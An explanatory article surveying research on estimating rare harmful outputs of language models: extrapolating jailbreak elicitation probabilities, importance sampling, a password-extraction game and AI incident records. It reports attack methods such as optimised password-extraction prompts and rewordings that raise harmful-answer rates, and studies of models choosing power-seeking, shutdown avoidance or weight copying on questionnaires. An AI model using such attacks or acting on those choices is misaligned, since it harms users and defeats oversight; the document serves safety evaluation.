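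## Experiments that forecast rare language model behaviour from small tests

Even when a language model refuses a dangerous request, researchers can calculate how likely it was to comply, which is called the elicitation probability. Insurers' records contain only the failures that happened, and nobody can measure how close an uneventful week came to a billion-dollar loss. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. They could check these forecasts because they had also measured the probabilities for the larger sets.

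### A score for near misses

If a model refuses each of 1,000 dangerous requests once, the refusals support only an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, from the 3/n rule. The requests' elicitation probabilities give more information, because the largest ones show which requests came closest to working. Comparing the largest of 100 with the largest of 1,000 also shows how quickly the worst case grows with the number of requests.

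Measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling would take millions of outputs per request, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a fixed sentence instead. For each dangerous substance, they chose one sentence containing a piece of harmful information. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, which takes a single run of the model. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this method understates the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues give this limitation as one reason for developing their own sampling method.

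The forecast uses a transformed probability, the elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

| Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | −3.03 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1% | 4.6 | −1.53 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.60 |

The inner logarithm spreads out the very small probabilities. The outer one removes the upper limit, so a straight line in ψ can rise forever without forecasting a probability above 1.

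### The line through the ten highest scores

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. This is the exponential case of the generalised Pareto distribution, with ξ = 0. To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 queries, those ten points run from about the level that one query in 100 exceeds to the level that one in 1,000 exceeds.

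The forecast for n queries is the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

−ln n = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The published formula has ln n − b in the brackets, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

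−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks in size from 9 to 6, so −ln p falls by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, and a is about −5.7. At 10,000 queries the exponent's size is 6/1.5 = 4, so the forecast probability is 10⁻⁴. At 100,000 it is 2.67, so the forecast is about 0.2%. With the published sign, the forecast at 10,000 would be 99.6%. The results below could not have come from forecasts that wrong, so the error is presumably a misprint.

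The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability about 3.2 times as high, the forecast at 100,000 queries would be 0.9%, compared with 0.04% if that probability were divided by 3.2.

### What a straight line assumes

Extreme value theory allows any value of ξ for the tail. Jones and colleagues justify ξ = 0 by analogy with training, which makes the assumption plausible but does not derive it. When developers train language models, the logarithm of average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so Jones and colleagues suggest that it may follow a similar line.

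A small departure from a straight line changes the forecast a lot. If ξ were 0.2 in the example, the forecast at 100,000 queries would be 7% instead of 0.2%. If ξ were −0.2, the forecast would be 0.01%, and no query would exceed about 0.1%, however many people sent. A straight line has no such ceiling, because the worst query's probability approaches 1 as n grows. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these values of ξ, since the standard error of the estimate is about 0.3.

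The choice of scale also matters here, as it did for the insurer's losses. If an analyst fitted the straight line to ln p instead of ψ, the same two measurements would give a probability of 10⁻³ at 10,000 queries and 1 at 100,000.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues tested a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores ψ. The two methods' tails roughly match those given by smoothness priors of order 2 and order 3. The comparison is imperfect because the other method uses only the ten highest scores.

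Both methods also assume that test and deployment queries come independently from the same distribution, so only the number of queries can differ between the two. The assumption fails if attackers change their approach after a refusal, users find new uses for a model, or what people ask changes in any other way.

### Forecasts for dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the harmful sentence. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the sentence's key word and scored the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They then split each set of queries into separate tests and deployments, and used the tests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment. Each deployment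 had 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices, described below.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful sentence for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
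| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability of a misaligned choice for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the worst query, an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average to bring the overall average up to 1.7. The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the risk less often than the log-normal method, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

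Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's error by 0.68, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08. Jones and colleagues conjecture that the Gumbel-tail method improved because the ten highest scores in a larger test lie further into the true tail. A larger test also improves the log-normal method's estimate of the bulk of the distribution, but errors in that estimate were not what limited its accuracy. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This figure comes from relatively few independent cases, because deployments this large allow only one test for each substance and model.

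The second row of the table is about how common especially dangerous queries are. For this, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone, given the start of the sentence, and thresholds from 10% to 90%. They made a forecast only if no query in the test had crossed the threshold. The Gumbel-tail method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the log-normal method by a factor of several thousand. As with the insurer's loss levels, a modest error in the score becomes a large error in the frequency. In the worked example, the line implies that one query in 24 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%, but this extrapolates much further than any of the experiments did.

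The third row is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when each gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

The probability of at least one harmful output can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For instance, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. The tests went up to 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues reached that number by resampling the same 100,000, so the largest deployments contained no new queries.

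The researchers also ran a smaller check without the fixed sentence. They sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The average error in the forecast for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of 3) when the highest probability in the test was used as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time. These results are encouraging and use a more realistic measure of harm, but the deployments were small, and 100 samples cannot measure probabilities much below 1%.

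Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether an automated attacker with a fixed budget should write a few queries with an expensive model or many with a cheap one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

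### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The same method can forecast harmful behaviour that no user asks for. Developers give a model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a medical assistant", and some prompts may accidentally make misaligned behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones. They combined these prompts with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights or other important information to an outside location. Each question had two options, and the elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned one.

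The error for the worst system prompt was only 0.06, but many of these probabilities were already high, which left little room for error. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the misaligned option above 50%, the Gumbel-tail method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. The two methods were about equally accurate when the answers to ten questions were averaged or otherwise combined. The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was again clearest in forecasting how many system prompts would cross 50%, where it was wrong by a factor of about 11 and the log-normal method by a factor of over 10,000.

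Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. This is a large gap for an estimate of catastrophic risk, because a model that chooses "resist the shutdown" on a questionnaire may not resist an actual shutdown.

None of their forecasts covers more than three powers of ten. They write that billions of queries would need "only … slightly more extrapolation", but a deployment of a billion queries is six powers of ten away from a test of 1,000, while a deployment of 100,000 is only two away. The line would have to stay straight for three times as far.

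### Real users' prompts

In the experiments above, a model wrote all the queries for a given substance from one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They chose prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

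Their analysis of the error helps to explain why. They divide it into three parts:

- The rank term is random error from having only a few high scores. It usually makes the forecast too high, because the highest score in a test tends to be rarer than its rank suggests, and because of the way the method fits the line. With ten scores, an exactly straight tail and a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst case for 4.6 times as many queries.
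- The curvature term appears if the tail bends. A tail heavier than exponential makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high.
- The occupancy term appears if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test happened to miss. It always lowers the forecast relative to the truth.

The first part fits the pattern in the original experiments, where overestimates were more common and grew with the length of the forecast. On the WildChat prompts, something outweighed the method's tendency to overestimate. For one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line through the top 50 of 250 scores forecast a worst case 1.8 orders of magnitude below the true worst case among 2,050 other prompts, a deployment only eight times as large as the test.

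The occupancy term is the most worrying of the three for catastrophic risk. If one query in 100,000 is especially dangerous, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a billion queries a day would include about 10,000. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores can still lie on a perfect line, but that line describes only the ordinary queries.

### Training a model to fit the line

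Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method cannot solve this problem if scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones. They propose instead to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores fall on the line.

At each training step, they take a large set of tasks and split it at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set. They draw the line through the fit set's highest scores, extend it, and compare it with the deployment set's highest scores. The quantity that training reduces is

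loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

where the sum runs over the deployment scores too rare for the fit set to reach. The weights wⱼ give every power of ten in deployment size equal importance. A new random split at each step matters, because with a fixed split the model learned to fit those particular tasks and the improvement did not carry over to others.

This objective alone does not favour safety, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use an "improving-only mask", which blocks any part of the training signal that would raise a task's risk score. The mask reduces the danger but does not rule it out, because all tasks share the model's parameters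 and lowering one task's score can raise another's.

The main language experiment is a password game. The system prompt gives the model a password it must never reveal, and users try to extract it. Most of the attacks come from four families of moderate difficulty. About 0.3% are much stronger attacks that the researchers had optimised by computer. A fit set of 44 attacks contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one. The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

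Training with this method reduced the squared forecast error on the new passwords by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of eight. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, and a statistical correction to the forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 powers of ten. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the method did no better than ordinary training (a factor of 14 compared with 15). Adding the statistical correction helped the method more, raising the factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

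Much of the improvement in the password game came from pushing the scores closer together, which reduces forecast errors even if the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the game, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to remove this effect, and the squared error was about five times larger than before training. They caution that other ways of rescaling would give other values. A second training method, which limits both the change in each score and the change in their spread, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. Most of that gain remained after rescaling, so the tails had become straighter. The side effects were small, but in each of the 40 WildChat sets held out for testing, at least one prompt became riskier, in some cases by a factor of about ten.

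Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. A model might learn to avoid the password in its first token and reveal it later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

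*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) also uses extreme value theory in training, but it trains a financial trading policy and aims to lower the policy's estimated extreme losses rather than make them predictable.

### Kinds of failure that training did not include

The model had not seen the seven test passwords, but it had trained on the same kinds of attack, including the rare, optimised ones. It could therefore learn to resist those attacks, which would bring their scores down towards the line. The result supports forecasts for new examples of known kinds of failure, but does not show what would happen with a kind of attack absent from training. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that they tested only the kinds they had trained on.

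The researchers tried one deliberate difference between the fit set and the deployment set. When the fit set contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment set contained the others, the squared error before training rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training reduced this error by a factor of 59, about as much as without the shift. But the training used samples of the deployment attacks, so the researchers already had examples of what they wanted to forecast. They state that the experiment does not test an unanticipated shift.

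Showing that test queries closely resemble deployment queries overall would not be enough either because, as with density estimates, two distributions can match closely overall and still have very different tails. As an example, Schwarzer and Niekum add a high-scoring group with a share of 2/n to an exponential distribution. With n at one million, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and modified distributions can be below 0.0001, while the score that one query in a million exceeds rises by 10 units. On the scale of ψ, a rise of 10 units takes an elicitation probability from one in a million to above 99.9%.

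A straight tail on known tasks is therefore weak evidence about unknown ones. The evidence would be stronger if training on some families of attack also straightened the tail for a family left out of training entirely. That experiment would be easy to add to the password game, and a failure would be as informative as a success.

### Follow-up studies and newer models

Angell and colleagues ran the closest follow-up by another team as part of their study. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every paraphrase, and used a random 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test involved little extrapolation because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. It also involved almost no new subject matter, because a random split leaves almost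 every original request with some paraphrases in the sample.

The same study found that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on the exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer. The most effective of 25 innocent rewordings raised that chance to 28%. A test with only one wording per request could miss a difference that large.

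These follow-ups used open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, while the original experiments used Claude models from 2024. The original work is difficult for outsiders to repeat. Schwarzer and Niekum replaced its questions about hazardous materials with the password game because replicating the questions would have required releasing potentially dangerous material.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by sampling progressively rarer events instead of extending a line. In these two models it measured excessively long output. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the paper does not present its results as estimates of how often this happens in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another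 sampling method and suggests using its estimates as inputs to the Gumbel-tail forecast. Better inputs would reduce the error in each of the ten highest scores, but the forecast would still depend on the line staying straight beyond them.

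## Experiments that measure rare outputs by sampling the tail directly

Researchers who can run a model can estimate how often it fails without extrapolating. They can use importance sampling, which means changing the model or its inputs so that failures become common, then correcting mathematically for the change. When this works, they observe the tail directly and do not have to assume that it has a smooth shape.

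### Reweighting

Let p(x) be the probability that a model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible outputs. Now suppose an altered model produces x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure probability = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

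The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which each failure counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), and everything else counts as zero. A researcher can therefore estimate it by drawing N outputs from the altered model, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by N. For any N, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the original model's failure probability, provided the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. If q(x) is zero for some of those failures, the estimate is too low on average.

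Suppose a model reveals a password in plain text twice in a million outputs and spells it backwards eight times in a million, so its true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. The table shows the results of sampling 100 outputs from each of three altered models.

| How often the altered model reveals the password | Weight of a plain failure | Weight of a backwards failure | Typical estimate from 100 outputs |
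|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 10%, backwards 40% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Plain 50%, backwards never | 0.000004 | None occur | 1 in 500,000 |
| Plain 50%, backwards 0.01% | 0.000004 | 0.08 | 1 in 500,000 |

The first altered model works well. About 50 of its 100 outputs are failures, so the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 1 in 100,000, with a random error of about 10%. Reaching the same accuracy by counting failures in the original model's outputs would take ten million outputs.

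The second altered model does not meet the condition, and its estimate stays five times too low however many outputs the researcher draws. The third meets the condition, but 99% of samples of 100 outputs contain no backwards failure and give the same low estimate. The other 1% almost always contain exactly one, whose huge weight raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,250, or 80 times too high. The average estimate over many samples is correct, but hardly any sample gives an estimate close to it.

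Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this error:

average squared relative error = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N

Here r is the share of the altered model's outputs that are failures. D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's, and is zero if the two are the same. For the first altered model, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so 100 outputs give an error of 10%. For the third, D is about 3,200, and the same accuracy takes about 640,000 outputs. To give an accurate estimate from few outputs, the altered model must therefore fail often and in roughly the same ways as the original.

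### Four methods on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) made the first direct comparison between importance sampling and extrapolation from a fitted distribution. It used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The models always output the highest-scoring next token, so only the inputs were random. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or fragments of Python code.

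Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain counting to find most of these tokens even once.

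Two of the methods extrapolated from values inside the model:

- The bell-curve method recorded the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, fitted a bell curve to it, and calculated how often the gap would close. A smoothness prior of order 3 leads to the same curve when its smoothness scale is infinite.
- The recombination method split the model's last internal values into two uncorrelated parts, treated those parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

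The other two were importance samplers, which altered the inputs and left the model unchanged. The token-by-token sampler treated each position separately, favouring tokens that tended to raise the target's score. The random-walk sampler changed one token at a time but favoured whole inputs with a high target score, so it could find tokens that raised the score only in combination.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. Its second column shows the loss from using the same best-fitting estimate for every token.

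| Model | Constant | Bell curve | Recombination | Token-by-token sampler | Random-walk sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The bell curve was barely better than a constant, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted its formula to fit the known answers. Recombination did better, but both samplers had lower average losses on every model. None of the methods was precise. A method whose estimates were all 3.8 times too low, or all 11 times too high, would also have an average loss of about 1.48.

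The samplers had the advantage of finding real inputs that produced the target token, and they could calculate each input's weight from known probabilities. Recombination relied on an independence assumption that was only roughly true. When Wu and Hilton gave recombination many more samples, its loss fell for a while but levelled off above the samplers', so the remaining error came from the assumption. The random-walk sampler overtook the token-by-token one on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more there.

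Importance sampling can also fail where extrapolation succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A sampler couldn't find one either, but the probability of any given output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. A sampler might similarly fail to find the input that makes a language model misbehave if the model does so only after a secret trigger phrase.

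### Estimates of zero

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* rates the samplers much less favourably. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the samplers often returned zero because they had found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton had therefore rescaled every method's estimates before scoring them, using the rescaling that gave the lowest loss against the true probabilities of the other tokens. Nobody could do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what the analyst wants to know.

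The paper replaces the loss with one that is finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − true value) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from the true value to the estimate

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, errors by the same factor in either direction receive about the same penalty. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is a proper scoring rule for any α, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

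The table gives average losses for α = 1.5, without rescaling but adjusted so that very rare tokens count about as much as less rare ones. The last column shows losses for a new method, described below.

| Model | Random-walk sampler | Token-by-token sampler | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

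The samplers now do worst, although the size of their losses depends heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. Correcting a bug in Wu and Hilton's code also helped recombination. The two evaluations are compatible because the samplers' output, once rescaled, was the best guide to which tokens were more likely, even though many of their raw estimates were useless.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

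The new method in that paper is a form of multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of internal values and calculates how close each comes to producing the target token. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting any fall below the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this with a higher cutoff each round until the target token appears. Each round multiplies the probability by about 0.4, so about 23 rounds are enough to reach one in a billion.

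The method has to assume a distribution of internal values for the random moves to follow. The paper uses a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 5 for each coordinate. It tested this choice by varying the tail index for 12 tokens from each of three input distributions on the two-layer model. For hexadecimal strings, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was zero with a tail index of 3, 8% with 5, 50% with 10 and 92% with a normal distribution. The choice had little effect for the other two input distributions. Splitting therefore replaces an assumption about the tail of the outputs with one about the tail of the model's internal values, and that assumption can still determine the estimate.

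The best method also depends on which errors matter more. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, it had a lower average loss than splitting on all three models. An analyst worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer recombination, which is also 300 to 400 times faster.

Some of the differences between methods reflect noise in the probabilities treated as true. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When the paper excluded tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model at α = 1.5. Among the remaining tokens, splitting's advantage was mainly on the rarer ones.

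### Harmful answers to fixed requests

In these experiments, the inputs were random and the model always gave the same output for a given input. Angell and colleagues instead kept the request fixed and sampled the model's outputs at random. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to comply. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, where an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

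Long answers make these weights unstable. In a 500-token answer, the weight is 145 if every token is 1% more likely under the original model than under the altered one, and 0.007 if every token is 1% less likely. The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original while producing many more harmful answers.

In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to check much smaller probabilities. Even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 answers would contain only about ten harmful ones. The study also reports far smaller values, including one of 5 in a trillion, but these depend on the method still working at probabilities far below those checked.

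Other models besides Llama-3.1-8B also gave harmful answers mainly under repeated sampling. The table gives the share of the same 313 requests that drew at least one harmful answer. For the single answer, the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
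| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one answer, but Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to fewer requests after 10,000.

For their forecasts of the worst case among held-out paraphrases, Angell and colleagues used a simple formula. If F is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ as

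1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of the tested queries exceed τ, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 63%. Unlike the Gumbel-tail forecast, this formula does not fit a curve to the tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest value in the test, just as the row of spikes gave zero for any loss the insurer had not recorded.

### Small changes in wording

The elicitation probability can change abruptly between the same paraphrases. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. The most effective of 25 rewordings, a request for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues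 drew 100 answers to each original and to its most harmful rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

This is evidence against smoothness across queries, the assumption that similar queries have similar elicitation probabilities. For the request about xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability rose about two-million-fold between two sentences with nearly the same meaning. If smoothness held, a developer could test a few thousand queries and interpolate between them, as the insurer does between losses of $140,000 and $160,000. But a smoothness prior that allowed such large jumps would have a very short smoothing width, so testing one wording would give almost no information about another. The probability might vary smoothly under some other measure of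 query similarity, but a developer would have to find that measure first.

The distribution of elicitation probabilities can be smooth even when similar queries have very different probabilities. Shuffling the probabilities at random among the queries would make neighbouring queries' probabilities unrelated but leave the distribution unchanged. Gumbel-tail forecasts need only the distribution to have a regular tail. The paraphrases therefore do not refute these forecasts, but do make it more important that the test contains the wordings people will actually use.

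### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events than Angell and colleagues could check. They gradually altered two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, to make each of 319 events more common. Most of the events required a particular token to appear somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Others required three tokens to appear together, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

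The experiments use single tokens because these allow precise reference values. As the model writes an ordinary output, researchers can add up the probability it gives the target token at every step until that token appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears, so even outputs without the token help estimate it. For the rarest events, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

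Yang and colleagues then asked how many outputs a method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value. Brute force needs about 3/p outputs for an event of probability p. This is the 3/n rule again, because 3/p trials give a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The table compares this number with the number their method needs on GPT-2 Small. Its last column includes the computation used to create the altered model.

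| Event | Probability | Brute-force outputs | Importance-sampling outputs | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50 (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The method saved less computation for three tokens in any order, partly because the altered model had to cover all six possible orders. For common events, creating the altered model took more computation than it saved. For example, brute force needed about 60 times less computation for an ordered sequence with a probability of 1 in 390. The method generally needed more outputs from Gemma-2 than from GPT-2 Small, about four times as many in one comparison of single-token events, so it is unclear how well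 it would work on the much larger models now in use.

These are large savings, and the reference values make them credible. But Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the altered model has missed an important way of failing. In the password example, the altered model that never spells the password backwards gives every failure the same weight. An analyst would see no sign of trouble in those weights, although the estimate is five times too low. Independent reference values would reveal the error, but nobody has them for most real harms.

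### Access to the model and a test for failure

All these methods need access to the model's internals. Wu and Hilton's samplers use its gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect its scores. Angell and colleagues alter its internal values, so someone who can only query a company's model could not use their method as it stands.

The methods also need a reliable way to recognise a failure. Checking for a token is easy, but Angell and colleagues had to use another language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Importance sampling estimates how often this judge would flag an output, including by mistake. If one output in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. More samples will reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias. A judge can also miss harm, and Angell and colleagues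 note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. They tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning, whereas an AI agent may cause harm through a long series of actions.

The insurer cannot apply importance sampling to its list of 50 incidents. It cannot sample from a world in which billion-dollar losses are common, and even if it could, it could not calculate the weights. They depend on the loss density P(x), which the insurer is trying to estimate, whereas the corresponding probability p(x) for a language model is known for any output x.

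## What records of AI incidents contain

The insurer in the running example knows the dollar loss from each of its 50 incidents. The main public records of AI incidents are collections of news reports that editors or language models have sorted by type of harm and, in some cases, rated for severity. They contain no comparable loss figures. Using a smoothness prior requires each incident's position on a continuous scale, which a severity rating doesn't provide.

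### How events enter the records

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review the submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An entry can therefore describe harm that nobody has proved, or harm that almost happened. An older severity scale on the database's website also includes near harm, and rates an incident "severe" if a few people died or were gravely injured, or almost were.

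The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news media. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) sorts actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and classes potential harm separately as hazards. One of the monitor's entries, OECD's *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026), is based on a survey in which 36% of American consumers said they were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. Because the entry describes willingness rather than an actual event, it contains no loss that an analyst could measure.

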